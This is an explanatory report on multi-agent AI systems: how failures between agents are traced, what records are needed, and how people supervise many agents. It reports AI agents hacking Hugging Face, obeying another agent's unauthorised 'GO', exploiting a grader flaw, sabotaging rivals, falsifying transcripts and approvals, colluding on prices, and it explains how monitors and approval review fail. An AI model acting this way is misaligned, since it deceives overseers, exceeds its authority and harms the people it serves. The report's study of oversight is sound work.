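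Even an agent's honest reasoning may explain only part of an event. One agent wrote that an action against Hugging Face fell outside its instructions, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the post as authorisation and continued. Its reasoning probably shows why it continued, but someone would also have to look at the sender to see that it had no authority to give the order.

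There is stronger evidence about the agents than about the people. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked the investigators to examine the period from 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal start, but nearly all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own investigation was outside METR's remit, so the account of who noticed the board in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says it marked any removals that mattered to its conclusions.

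### Open channels at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* on 3 September 2026. Its researchers told 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, and gave each agent its own computing environment and a mathematical persona. The agents could communicate through a public board, direct messages and a shared library. When an automatic grader accepted a proof, the program added it to the library for all to read. The instructions forbade cheating, with zero credit as the penalty.

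In just under an hour, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. Then one of them found a flaw in the grader, and the group exploited it to get answers to the other 34 accepted in the next 27 minutes. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the cheating spread mainly through the agents' shared library. Agents that opened it to learn good technique found the false proofs and copied the trick. Each problem closed as soon as the grader accepted an answer, so cheating agents closed problems that honest agents were still working on. Nine agents ignored the rule against cheating from the start, and five others cheated after first refusing. One of the five reasoned that the threat of zero credit "now appears to be a bluff", since it had seen others cheat without penalty.

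Objections spread through the same channels. Twenty-four agents refused to cheat and resisted in some way. One examined the library, worked out what had happened and privately warned three others. Another tested the flaw to confirm it, declined to exploit it and posted a public warning. Some stopped working in protest, and several sent the organisers proposals for fixing the grader, but these went to a feedback address that nobody read until the run was over. The agents couldn't remove a false proof or penalise whoever had submitted it, so their objections did not stop the cheating. The remaining 62 agents never noticed the cheating.

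DeepMind's researchers conclude that developers should give agents attractive, structured, auditable and monitored channels. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, they argue that agents will otherwise set up back-channels that nobody monitors. They also want rules for settling disputes and penalties that increase with repeated offences. Clark adds that once agents use a known channel, people can watch it for deception and perhaps intervene. OpenAI agrees at least that communication between agents is not a problem in itself, and it deploys systems whose agents work on the same task and send messages through a collaboration tool.

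The study supports part of this argument. Because the proofs were in a library that everyone could open, the objecting agents could identify the false ones and explain the flaw. The researchers also knew where to look afterwards. OpenAI's agents objected too, and some wrote that the attack was unethical and left the board, but all this happened in a place OpenAI's leaders didn't know about.

The study is much weaker evidence that open channels prevent harm. It can't show how the same agents would have behaved without channels. Fewer might have cheated, since most of the copying depended on the library. The public board did not inform 62 of the 100 agents. No person was watching, so the study didn't test whether a human monitor would have noticed in time. Since the incident, OpenAI has expected its staff to pause an activity after an alert of the highest severity if they can't rule out a false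 alarm within 30 minutes. In DeepMind's run, even if an alert had come at the moment of the discovery, that 30-minute limit would have ended three minutes too late.

The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it was probably not a fluke. But if those runs used the same model, faulty grader and rule of closing solved problems, they are weak evidence about other settings. A grader without the flaw, or a library that held new proofs for checking, might have changed the result more than any rule about messages.

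The main evidence that agents without a communication channel will build one is the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI explains differently. It believes they learned to communicate in training tasks that allowed it and then kept doing so in tasks that did not. If so, providing official channels in training could encourage agents to build unofficial ones elsewhere, and developers would also have to train agents to recognise when they should work alone.

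Some agents need to work alone. ExploitGym was meant to measure what a single agent could do, and an official board would have spoiled the measurement. In the firm, a checking bot that discusses every invoice with the bill bot may adopt its conclusions, and an open board would let text from a supplier reach the bot that can pay. The owner can still make communication auditable by having the firm's software save each four-entry form and show it on request. That channel is easy to read, but the bots have little reason to prefer it, so the owner also has to close the others.

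## Failures that arise between agents and how they are traced

An owner who saves every form the bots exchange can look up what each bot received, but may still find that no bot made a mistake. Suppose an invoice looks too high. The owner has told the bill bot to hold a disputed invoice until the supplier explains the amount, and the mail bot not to write to suppliers about an invoice until the bill bot has finished with it. The bill bot marks the invoice as in progress. The calendar bot is set to show only deadlines that nobody is handling, so it removes the reminder. Nobody writes to the supplier, and a month later the supplier charges a late fee.

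This is a failure of interaction, in which each agent follows its instructions acceptably but the joint result is bad. If the mail bot had copied the amount wrongly, the mistake would be the mail bot's, even though another bot made the payment. The boundary is not sharp, because people can disagree about what is acceptable. One could fault the bill bot for not asking about an invoice that had been waiting for two weeks, as a careful accountant would have, and could also fault the owner for writing instructions that block one another.

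Testing each bot separately would not have revealed the problem. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues more generally that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers that all work as designed, so checking each controller cannot replace checking the whole system.

Information can also be lost as agents pass it on, even when no agent states anything false. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes agents working on a mathematics problem. One solver reached the correct answer, 55. A summariser reported only that the solvers' results were inconsistent, which was true, and in the next round the same solver answered 28. Dividing the work means that no agent has to understand the whole task. Gao and colleagues consider such losses hard to trace because only someone with that understanding can tell which details a summary may safely omit.

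### Three experiments on agents in conflict

Anthropic's tests of August 2026 include three cases in which each agent behaved sensibly but the result was bad. In one, Anthropic told three copies of a model to migrate the same program, each to a different language. Each instruction was reasonable, but the agents could fulfil only one of the three. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another, and some disguised their interference as another agent's work. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model. It had already seen similar behaviour in real use.

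Anthropic counted an episode as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all agreed on a resolution. By that count, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 reached a truce in a minority of episodes, and Mythos 5 did in 98%. The 98% overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some of those episodes one agent locked out the others and later restored their access. An owner would also want to know how much damage the agents did before they reached a truce.

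A truce between agents may leave people without the work they asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to compare the performance of their versions and let the winner keep the program. The agent working in Rust looked for measurements that would seem neutral but favour its own version. It won, and the other agents abandoned their users' orders. In other episodes, the agents cleaned up and asked a person to intervene, which is better because the people who gave the orders should decide which ones to withdraw.

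The test in which sellers matched one another's prices used a Bertrand game, where sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. In theory, competition should push prices down towards the wholesale price. Suppose the wholesale price is 10 and three sellers each charge 14, sharing 300 customers equally. Each earns 100 × 4 = 400 per round. A seller that drops to 13 takes all the customers and earns 300 × 3 = 900, but if the others follow, each earns only 300 per round from then on. A seller that expects many more rounds therefore has good reason to match the others' prices.

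The agents did so even without a direct channel between them. Each agent served its own seller well but harmed customers. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whose interests one considers.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or companies. When a prompt encouraged buyers to collude, some models did so in almost every market and others consistently refused. Without such a prompt, none colluded, unlike Anthropic's agents, though the models and markets also differed. Agents can clearly collude unprompted, but it would be wrong to assume that they always will.

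In one run of the job-queue test, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,500. At 30 requests a second per agent, the highest rate in the test, one agent would need about 22 hours to send 2.4 million requests, while 20 agents would need just over an hour. The result shows wasted requests more clearly than lost work, because the system might not have accepted many more than 117 jobs from agents that sent requests less often.

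### What a single agent would avoid or hide

A multi-persona agent that received all three migration orders would have them in one context. It would be unlikely to mistake the other orders for hostile acts, and it would have no rival to lock out. But it might hide the conflict by choosing one language and telling all three users that the migration had succeeded, or by carrying out the orders in turn so that only the last version remained. Three agents fighting each other leave locked accounts and broken programs, which somebody will eventually notice. If a single agent quietly chose a language, the only sign might be one sentence in a long transcript.

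Anthropic did not give contradictory orders to a single agent, so the experiment does not show how often an agent would stop and ask. A developer could easily test this by giving an agent two incompatible orders a few hundred times and counting how often it mentions the conflict.

A single agent would make the pricing problem worse. If one agent set prices for every seller, it would know all their costs and could choose the most profitable price without sending a message. Separate agents can still compete, and if they agree on prices in writing, an investigator can read the agreement.

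With the job queue, the benefit depends on who owns the agents. One agent that handles all of a firm's jobs can put them in order and request turns for all of them. It cannot do this for other firms' jobs, so a thousand firms with one such agent each could still flood a shared system.

A single agent might also have prevented the firm's late fee. It would have had all three of the owner's instructions in its context, and a good model might have noticed that they blocked one another. But it might equally have followed them one by one and removed the reminder.

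### The taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues

Anthropic built these situations to see what would happen, whereas *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures from seven existing multi-agent frameworks. Expert annotators first studied 150 traces without a fixed list of categories, named the problems they found, and revised the definitions until they could apply them consistently. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled 1,642 traces, and its agreement with the human labels was 0.77.

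The resulting taxonomy has 14 kinds of failure in three categories. The percentages are shares of all the failures labelled in the larger collection.

| Category | Share | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation's history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
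| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) |
| Verification of the task | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking little or nothing (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The second category accounts for a third of the failures, but not all of these would disappear if one agent did all the work. Its largest item, acting against one's own reasoning, requires only one agent, and a single agent can also drift from a task or fail to ask a question. The two items that most clearly need a second agent, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, together make up less than 3%.

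That figure may be too low, because an omission leaves less evidence in a trace than a repeated step does. The percentages also depend on which frameworks and models the researchers included, and they differ in the paper's smaller samples. The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist than as a forecast of what will go wrong in the firm.

Shekkizhar and colleagues derived a second taxonomy, with 20 kinds of failure, from traces of agents built on 2026 models. The agents had private documents and often conflicting interests. Most contacted another agent only when the task explicitly named something that agent held. One agent working on an antitrust case reported that it had not received two documents, although agents it never contacted had both. The researchers found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source. They did not estimate how common each kind of failure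 is, and they relied partly on other agents to label the traces.

Some evaluators judge each agent by how well it serves the interests of the person or company it represents, because a good joint result can hide bad conduct. In one dispute over a service outage, both agents filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten checks on the outcome. Those checks did not detect that the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the outage.

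### Defining the responsible agent and step

To repair a system, a developer has to know which agent failed and when. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define both by imagining a correction. Let τ be the record of a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now replace what agent i did at step t with a correct action, leave the earlier steps unchanged, and let the later steps change accordingly. Call this corrected run τ′. Agent i made a decisive error at step t if:

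Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

Zhang and colleagues trace a failed run to an error whose correction alone would have made the run succeed. Suppose the mail bot copies an amount of 900 dollars as 990, and the bill bot pays it without checking the order. Correcting the copy would have prevented the overpayment, and so would checking the order. When several corrections would work, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest, so they would hold the mail bot responsible. The owner might still prefer to repair the bill bot, since checking the order would also catch a supplier's mistakes.

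The definition is harder to apply to two independent mistakes. Suppose the mail bot writes 990 and the bill bot also pays the invoice twice. The firm would still lose money if only one mistake were corrected, so strictly speaking neither is decisive. Zhang and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the agents also act correctly after the corrected step. The mail bot's error then counts as decisive, but only because correcting it is assumed to prevent the double payment as well.

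A simpler test is to remove one agent and see whether the failure stops, but the result can mislead developers. In Anthropic's migration test, removing any one of the three agents would leave two with incompatible orders. Four sellers who match prices can continue as three, and a queue that 20 agents have flooded will hardly recover when one leaves. In all three cases, a developer relying on the removal test would wrongly clear every agent. In the firm, the developer could wrongly blame the mail bot, because removing it would end the overpayments by cutting off the invoices.

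The cause of a failure therefore sometimes lies outside the agents, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues. It advises developers to rule out a faulty test or a broken environment before blaming an agent, for example by running the same agent in a different environment. If the evidence fits several causes equally well, the correct verdict is "unresolved". A sensible report on the firm's late fee would identify the three conflicting instructions as the cause, rather than the bots.

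### How well programs find the error

Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark, Who&When, to test whether language models can find decisive errors. It contains 184 logs of failed attempts to answer practical questions. Of these, 126 come from teams that a program assembled separately for each question, and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team of five agents designed by people, and have up to 130 steps.

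Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs, or 27 minutes per log. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels, and they settled these cases by discussion. They read the logs to judge what a correction would have achieved, but did not run the corrected version. The benchmark's answers are therefore careful opinions, and a program that disagrees with one is not necessarily wrong.

The researchers had GPT-4o search the logs in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading everything at once worked best for finding the agent that made the mistake, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading step by step worked best for finding the step where it occurred, but averaged only 14.2%, compared with about 11.6% for choosing a step at random, averaged the same way.

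Methods published in 2026 do considerably better. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) present EMFA, which first has a model work out which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then traces that information backwards from the visible failure, marking where an error entered, where later agents passed it on, and where it was corrected. It separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four suspect steps, and the model judges for each whether correcting it would have prevented the failure.

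The table compares EMFA with the 2025 methods and with CHIEF, an earlier method that also uses a graph of the run. All figures are percentages, and none of the methods received the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Whole log at once, 2025 | 53.4 | 3.5 | 51.1 | 13.5 |
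| Step by step, 2025 | 32.8 | 8.8 | 26.0 | 15.3 |
| CHIEF, 2026 | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA, 2026 | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

EMFA identified the correct step in 19 of Magentic-One's logs and CHIEF in 17, a difference that could easily be chance, but the improvement since 2025 is much too large to explain that way. Still, anyone relying on EMFA would look at the wrong step in two thirds of the long logs and half of the short ones. Liao and colleagues ran it mainly on GPT-4o, an old model, and got lower step accuracy from three newer open models, perhaps because they designed the method around GPT-4o. They did not try the strongest models of 2026.

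*ASCon* (2026) reports higher results on its main test, 81.6% for agents and 63.9% for steps, but that test uses different failures from Who&When, so the figures do not show that it would beat EMFA on Who&When.

Developers can get more reliable information from many failures than from one. On the Magentic-One logs, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods attributed more decisive errors to the web-browsing agent than to any other agent, as the experts did. A developer could use that overall pattern to decide which agent to improve, even though many of the individual attributions were wrong. The pattern would be of little use to an owner who wants to know why the firm overpaid one supplier in October.

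### Failures without a decisive step

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) compared published scores with rules that ignore the log's contents. On Who&When, always naming the first step is right for 16% of the generated teams, and always naming the last is right for 12% of the Magentic-One logs. The best methods of 2026 clearly beat these rules. Naagarajan and Streif also cite a published step accuracy of 51.6% for the generated teams, slightly above EMFA's.

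They obtained a very different result on customer-service tasks in which one agent dealt with a simulated customer. On three sets of these runs, always naming the last step as the point of failure was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. Most of the agents had given up, and by convention the label marked the step where they gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs, they found a step that made success impossible in only 66 of them, or 11%. In the others, the agent could still have completed the task when it stopped.

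The share varies widely, from none of the failures for one agent to 87% on another benchmark. These figures come from single agents, so they do not show what share to expect in teams. They do show that using one agent solves only half of the problem, because the owner of a multi-persona agent already knows which agent failed but may have just as much trouble finding the step responsible, if there is one.

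Developers cannot count on an error message to prompt them to look for the cause of a failure. In the experiments for *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite of tests for multi-agent systems, failed runs often finished without any error signal. Several models acting as judges also disagreed about the cause when given the same answers and definitions of failure.

### What a usable record contains

Much of this guesswork is necessary because the software didn't log facts it could have saved at the time. To trace a bad payment, the owner needs to know which agent acted, who gave it the job, where its information came from and what it was allowed to do. The values in this example are invented.

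| Part of the record | Example | What the owner can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Bill bot, run 312, with the versions of its model and instructions | Which agent acted, and under which instructions |
| Delegation | Owner to bill bot: pay listed suppliers up to 1,000 dollars each, until 31 October | Whose authority the agent used, and its limits |
| Message origin | Form 204 from the mail bot, made from email 88 | Where the amount came from |
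| Permissions at the time | Payments up to 1,000 dollars; no access to the mailbox | What the agent could have done or read |

If the firm pays 990 dollars instead of 900, the owner can trace the payment to form 204 and the form to email 88. If the amount in the email is 900 dollars, the mail bot probably copied it wrong, and if it is 990, the error probably came from the supplier. Without the email's number on the form, the owner would have to search the mailbox and guess which message the mail bot had used.

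The software has to write these entries itself, because an agent's own statements can be false. Agents in Anthropic's migration test disguised their actions as one another's, and some of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident altered what their transcripts showed. In a contract negotiation that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, an agent reported "Approved and filed" although its lead agent found no record of an approval. The name on an entry is also weak evidence of which agent acted if the bill bot's account can edit the log or the mail bot shares its login.

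The record also needs to include the limits of each delegation, since these can change. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw agents drop, narrow or broaden limits such as price ceilings when passing on a task, and act on approvals that had expired. Without the recorded limits, an owner who finds that the bill bot now has permission to pay 1,000 dollars doesn't know whether it had that permission on the day of the payment.

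A multi-persona agent has a short chain of delegation, but the bank sees the same login whether the mail reader or the bookkeeper persona makes a payment. To tell them apart, the program would have to log the active persona with every tool call. Even then, the entry would show only which role the model was playing, since every persona has the same powers.

Existing standards cover parts of this record. In the A2A protocol, the agent card identifies the service and the login identifies the program that makes a request, but neither establishes which person authorised a particular payment. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a general web standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020, comes closer by letting a program obtain an access token that names both the person it acts for and the program itself. The token can also list earlier programs in the chain, but a bank that follows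 the standard must not use them when deciding whether to allow the payment.

Such a token still wouldn't connect the payment to email 88. As of October 2026, Shekkizhar and colleagues list structured fields for the origin of information among the features that agent protocols need to add. A firm that buys its bots from different companies therefore has to agree on such fields with each of them, or have its own software attach the email's number to every form.

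## How people supervise many agents at once

A complete record lets the owner explain a bad payment afterwards, but to prevent one, somebody has to supervise the bots while they work. The supervisor has to notice when something needs attention, understand it, decide what to do and be able to stop the bots. An owner who knows why the bill bot is overpaying but can't block its bank login can't stop the payments.

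All of this gets harder when the bots run in parallel. The owner can look at only one bot at a time, so a problem in another may go unnoticed. To understand the problem, the owner may need to know what a third bot did an hour ago, as with the late fee that came from three sensible instructions. Several decisions may need the owner's attention at once, and while the owner thinks about one, the other bots carry on with whatever information they have. Stopping one bot may not be enough, because after the owner halts the mail bot, the bill bot can keep working through forms the mail bot already sent.

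People can notice something long before they understand it, as happened with the message board at OpenAI. A commentary on that case in War on the Rocks, a defence and security publication, argues that systems of agents spread action across models, operators, companies and infrastructure. People then remain formally responsible, but there may be no single person who can understand what is happening and intervene.

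### Fan-out

Research on robot operators offers a way to estimate how many agents one person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the idea that a robot becomes less effective the longer its operator ignores it. Neglect time is how long the robot can run before its effectiveness drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at the same time:

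fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a bot runs for 20 minutes unattended and then needs 4 minutes of attention. During those 20 minutes, the owner can attend to five other bots for 4 minutes each. The fan-out is therefore 20 / 4 + 1 = 6.

The result depends heavily on what counts as attention. Cummings and Mitchell, who studied people controlling several drones, added waiting times to the formula, including time lost because the operator has lost track of what a vehicle is doing. If the owner needs 2 minutes each time to catch up on what a bot is doing, the fan-out falls to 20 / (4 + 2) + 1 = 4.3, or about four bots.

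Olsen and Wood's 2004 paper *Fan-out* divides interaction time into four parts. The operator checks all the robots and picks one, recalls what it was doing, works out a solution and gives the command. Giving the command is usually a minor part. With more robots, the operator has more to check and recall, so interaction time grows with the size of the group. If each bot beyond the first adds 15 seconds of checking to a 4-minute visit, an owner with five bots spends 4 + 4 × 0.25 = 5 minutes per visit. The formula then gives a limit of 20 / 5 + 1 = 5 bots, which the owner has reached.

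The "+ 1" in the formula assumes that a robot keeps working while its operator deals with it, as a car does while someone steers it. If agents instead stop working while they wait for an answer, the owner can still look after six of them, but only five are working on average.

Neglect time was difficult to measure. Olsen and Wood first left simulated robots alone and timed them until they got stuck or reached their goal. These times were much longer than those in actual use, because people redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or didn't trust it with a distant goal. A developer who advertises that an agent can work alone for hours may be making the same mistake, since a careful owner would want to check its work sooner.

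Software agents can also fail without their owners noticing. When the simplest of these robots hit a tree, they stopped, and the operator could see that. A bill bot that has misread an invoice keeps paying bills at its normal speed. Its neglect time has ended, but the owner can't know this without checking. The formula is therefore more reliable for agents that ask for help than for agents that go wrong without any visible sign.

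### When agents depend on one another

Olsen and Wood sought rules about independent robots, which an operator can consider separately. The firm's bots are not independent, because the bill bot needs the mail bot's forms. If the mail bot stalls, the bill bot soon runs out of work.

Suppose six agents form a chain that stops whenever one of them stalls, and each stalls at random, on average once every 20 minutes of running. The chain runs for an average of 20 / 6 minutes, or 3 minutes and 20 seconds, before it stops. If the owner takes 4 minutes to repair each stall, the chain spends more time waiting than working. The owner could just about keep up with six separate agents that stalled at the same rate.

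Dependence between agents can also reduce the owner's work. If six copies of one model stop because the bank has changed its login page, one answer may restart them all. But the owner needs software that recognises the six requests as the same problem, since answering them separately takes 24 minutes.

A more serious difficulty is that a problem can spread while the owner is looking elsewhere. The cheating in Google DeepMind's swarm, for example, lasted 27 minutes. A person who checked each agent every 24 minutes could have found the first agents that cheated, but by then others would have copied them. The neglect time that matters for such a group is how long the whole group can run before it does something unacceptable. This may be much shorter than the neglect time of any member, and testing the members separately won't reveal it.

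A single agent that switches personas avoids most of this because it does one job at a time. Suppose each of the firm's three jobs runs for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of the owner's attention. Three bots that start together all finish running after 20 minutes, and the owner can deal with them one after another by minute 32. The single agent needs 72 minutes. Both designs take 12 minutes of the owner's time, but the single agent never has two requests waiting, and the owner has only one conversation to return to.

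The single agent is also easy to stop, though the owner can't easily stop only part of it. Halting the bookkeeper persona also halts the mail and calendar personas, whereas the owner of three bots can cancel one bot's bank login and leave the other two running. The advantage of having personas take turns disappears if the owner starts several multi-persona agents at once or one of them starts subagents.

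### How approvals fill the hour

Many systems keep a person in control by having agents ask before they act. If 30 agents each make four requests an hour and a person needs half a minute to answer each request, answering them takes the person's whole hour (30 × 4 × 0.5 = 60 minutes).

Delays begin well before the hour is full, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly s minutes, queueing theory gives:

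average wait = s × ρ / (2 × (1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the share of the person's time that the requests take up.

| Agents | Minutes of review per hour | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 8 seconds |
| 20 | 40 | 30 seconds |
| 27 | 54 | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 29 | 58 | 7 minutes 15 seconds |
| 30 | 60 | Keeps growing |

The last rows of the table are somewhat too pessimistic. An agent waiting for an answer makes no new requests, so the queue eventually levels off, and the firm pays for agents that are often idle. The table also leaves out meals, phone calls and any request that needs real thought.

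A person under this pressure can keep up by reading less. At ten seconds per request, reviewing the requests from 30 agents takes only 20 minutes an hour, but ten seconds isn't enough to compare an invoice with an order. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, which is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well for a while.

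### What users of a coding agent do

Usage data show people moving away from approving every step an agent takes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, including sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

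Experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often, but they also interrupt more. Anthropic interprets this as people watching for trouble instead of approving each action. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so automatic approval may also rise partly because people learn where the setting is. The data don't show whether the interruptions came in time or how many mistakes people missed.

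On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions help supervisors notice when an agent needs attention, but they also give them more requests to answer. Anthropic can't tell whether Claude Code stopped at the right moments.

The study doesn't report how many agents one person ran at once (the fan-out), but the length of a turn gives a rough idea. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and a user who needs another 45 seconds to read the result could keep up with two sessions. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. If checking 45 minutes of work takes 15 minutes, the fan-out is 45 / 15 + 1 = 4. So an agent that works 60 times as long may only double the number of agents a person can supervise, because it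 leaves more to check.

Harder tasks also got less human supervision. On Anthropic's public interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, people had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, since the model that classified the actions sometimes wrongly labeled them as having human involvement.

### Methods of supervising a group

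An organisation that can't review everything has to choose what its people focus on. The table shows what a person has to do under each of the main methods, which can be combined.

| Method | Part of supervision it mainly helps | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Approving only consequential acts | Deciding | Answer each request before the act |
| Reading a sample of traces | Noticing and understanding | Read at set times, after the acts |
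| One orchestrator that answers to the person | Understanding and deciding | Review one result per task |
| Models that monitor the agents | Noticing | Respond to each alert |
| Enforced limits | Deciding | Set the limits in advance and revise them |
| Stopping the whole group | Stopping | Decide quickly, and seldom |

Official advice differs on which actions need approval. *Working with agents*, guidance from Britain's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), recommends human approval before anything writes to a system. For the firm, this would include every calendar entry. IMDA suggests approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and any actions users choose to restrict, such as purchases above a certain amount.

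Reviewing only irreversible actions can save a great deal of time. If 30 agents each take 200 actions an hour, reviewing all 6,000 for half a minute each would take 50 hours. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions on its public interface appear irreversible. At that rate, a person would review 48 actions in 24 minutes. But nearly half of the actions it studied came from software engineering, where people can usually undo a change. The share would be far higher for a mail bot that sends emails or a bill bot that makes payments. The main objection is that a series of harmless acts can cause harm. A rule about irreversible acts would not have covered the calendar bot's removal of the reminder, which helped cause the late fee.

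Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, combines several levels of approval, according to IMDA. It reads files without asking, asks once per session before editing them, and can save permission for a particular command. It asks again if a previously approved command later looks suspicious. It also explains complicated commands in plain language, which should help people who have to decide quickly. IMDA doesn't report whether people using these settings catch more errors.

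IMDA recommends checking whether reviewers are still paying attention by tracking how often they reject or change what an agent proposes, and how fast they answer. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything, or that the agent is good, since a perfect reviewer of an agent that errs 1% of the time would approve 99% of its requests. The owner could get clearer evidence by occasionally inserting a test invoice with a known error. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the firm can estimate that review stops roughly 60% of such errors, give or take about 20 points.

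Reading agents' traces afterwards adds no delay. Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, supervises the simplest 60% of its internal IT requests, such as password resets, this way. The agent resolves these with the employee who asked, and a reviewer reads a sample biweekly. For the next 30%, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reasons that it can reverse every action in the first group. This seems too confident, because the group also includes requests for access. If the agent grants access by mistake, the company can withdraw it, but the employee may already have read something they shouldn't have.

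Sampling works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. If a fault appears in a share f of traces, a reviewer needs to read about 3 / f traces to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, and must still recognise it. That means about 60 traces for a fault in 5% of them and about 300 for a fault in 1%. At two minutes per trace, reading 300 takes ten hours, and finding a fault that occurs once in a thousand traces would take 100 hours.

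### Defra's trial and the single point of contact

Another way to save attention is to put one agent between the person and the rest. Defra's *Agent swarms* describes a trial of this in January and February 2025. An orchestrator directed three specialist agents that analysed farming policy documents. One judged clarity, structure and tone, one looked for missing information and one flagged vague language or unclear requirements. The orchestrator chose which one to call as the discussion went on, and all the agents shared the full conversation. A human reviewer could approve the finished analysis or send it back for more work. The program also limited the number of tool calls so the agents couldn't run indefinitely.

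The reviewer in this trial made one decision per analysis, however many exchanges the agents needed, which saved effort. The work was also fairly safe, since the agents only read documents and commented on them. But Defra hadn't yet defined how to measure the quality of the analysis, so the trial didn't show that the swarm did better than one agent, which was Defra's hypothesis, or that the reviewers caught bad analyses. Defra tested only two versions of Claude and concluded that the interface for human supervisors needed more work. Because the specialists shared the full history, they also had much in common with one agent that changes personas.

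The main objection to supervising agents through an orchestrator is that the person sees only what the orchestrator passes on. Adding orchestrators also shifts work to models rather than removing it. If five orchestrators each direct six agents, a person can talk to five agents instead of 30, but the orchestrators now make decisions that the person used to make.

A partial remedy is for people to check the work midway as well as at the end. Bank of Singapore uses agents to draft memos on the sources of its clients' wealth. People check the agents' assessment of the income and financial documents before the final review, so they can catch a misread tax form before it affects the polished memo. The bank's staff still make the decisions about clients.

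### Monitors, limits and the stop button

No person can read everything that 30 agents write, but a model can. IMDA recommends using agents to watch other agents for anomalies, alongside simpler alarms for events such as attempts to enter a forbidden system. An alert helps only if the person who receives it recognises its importance, which OpenAI's responders failed to do in June 2026.

False alarms are the monitor's main weakness. Suppose one of the 6,000 actions in an hour is harmful, and the monitor detects it but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The person receives about 61 alerts, of which one is real. At two minutes per alert, reviewing them takes about two hours for every hour the agents run. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would cut this to about 14 minutes. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may also miss the errors that they miss.

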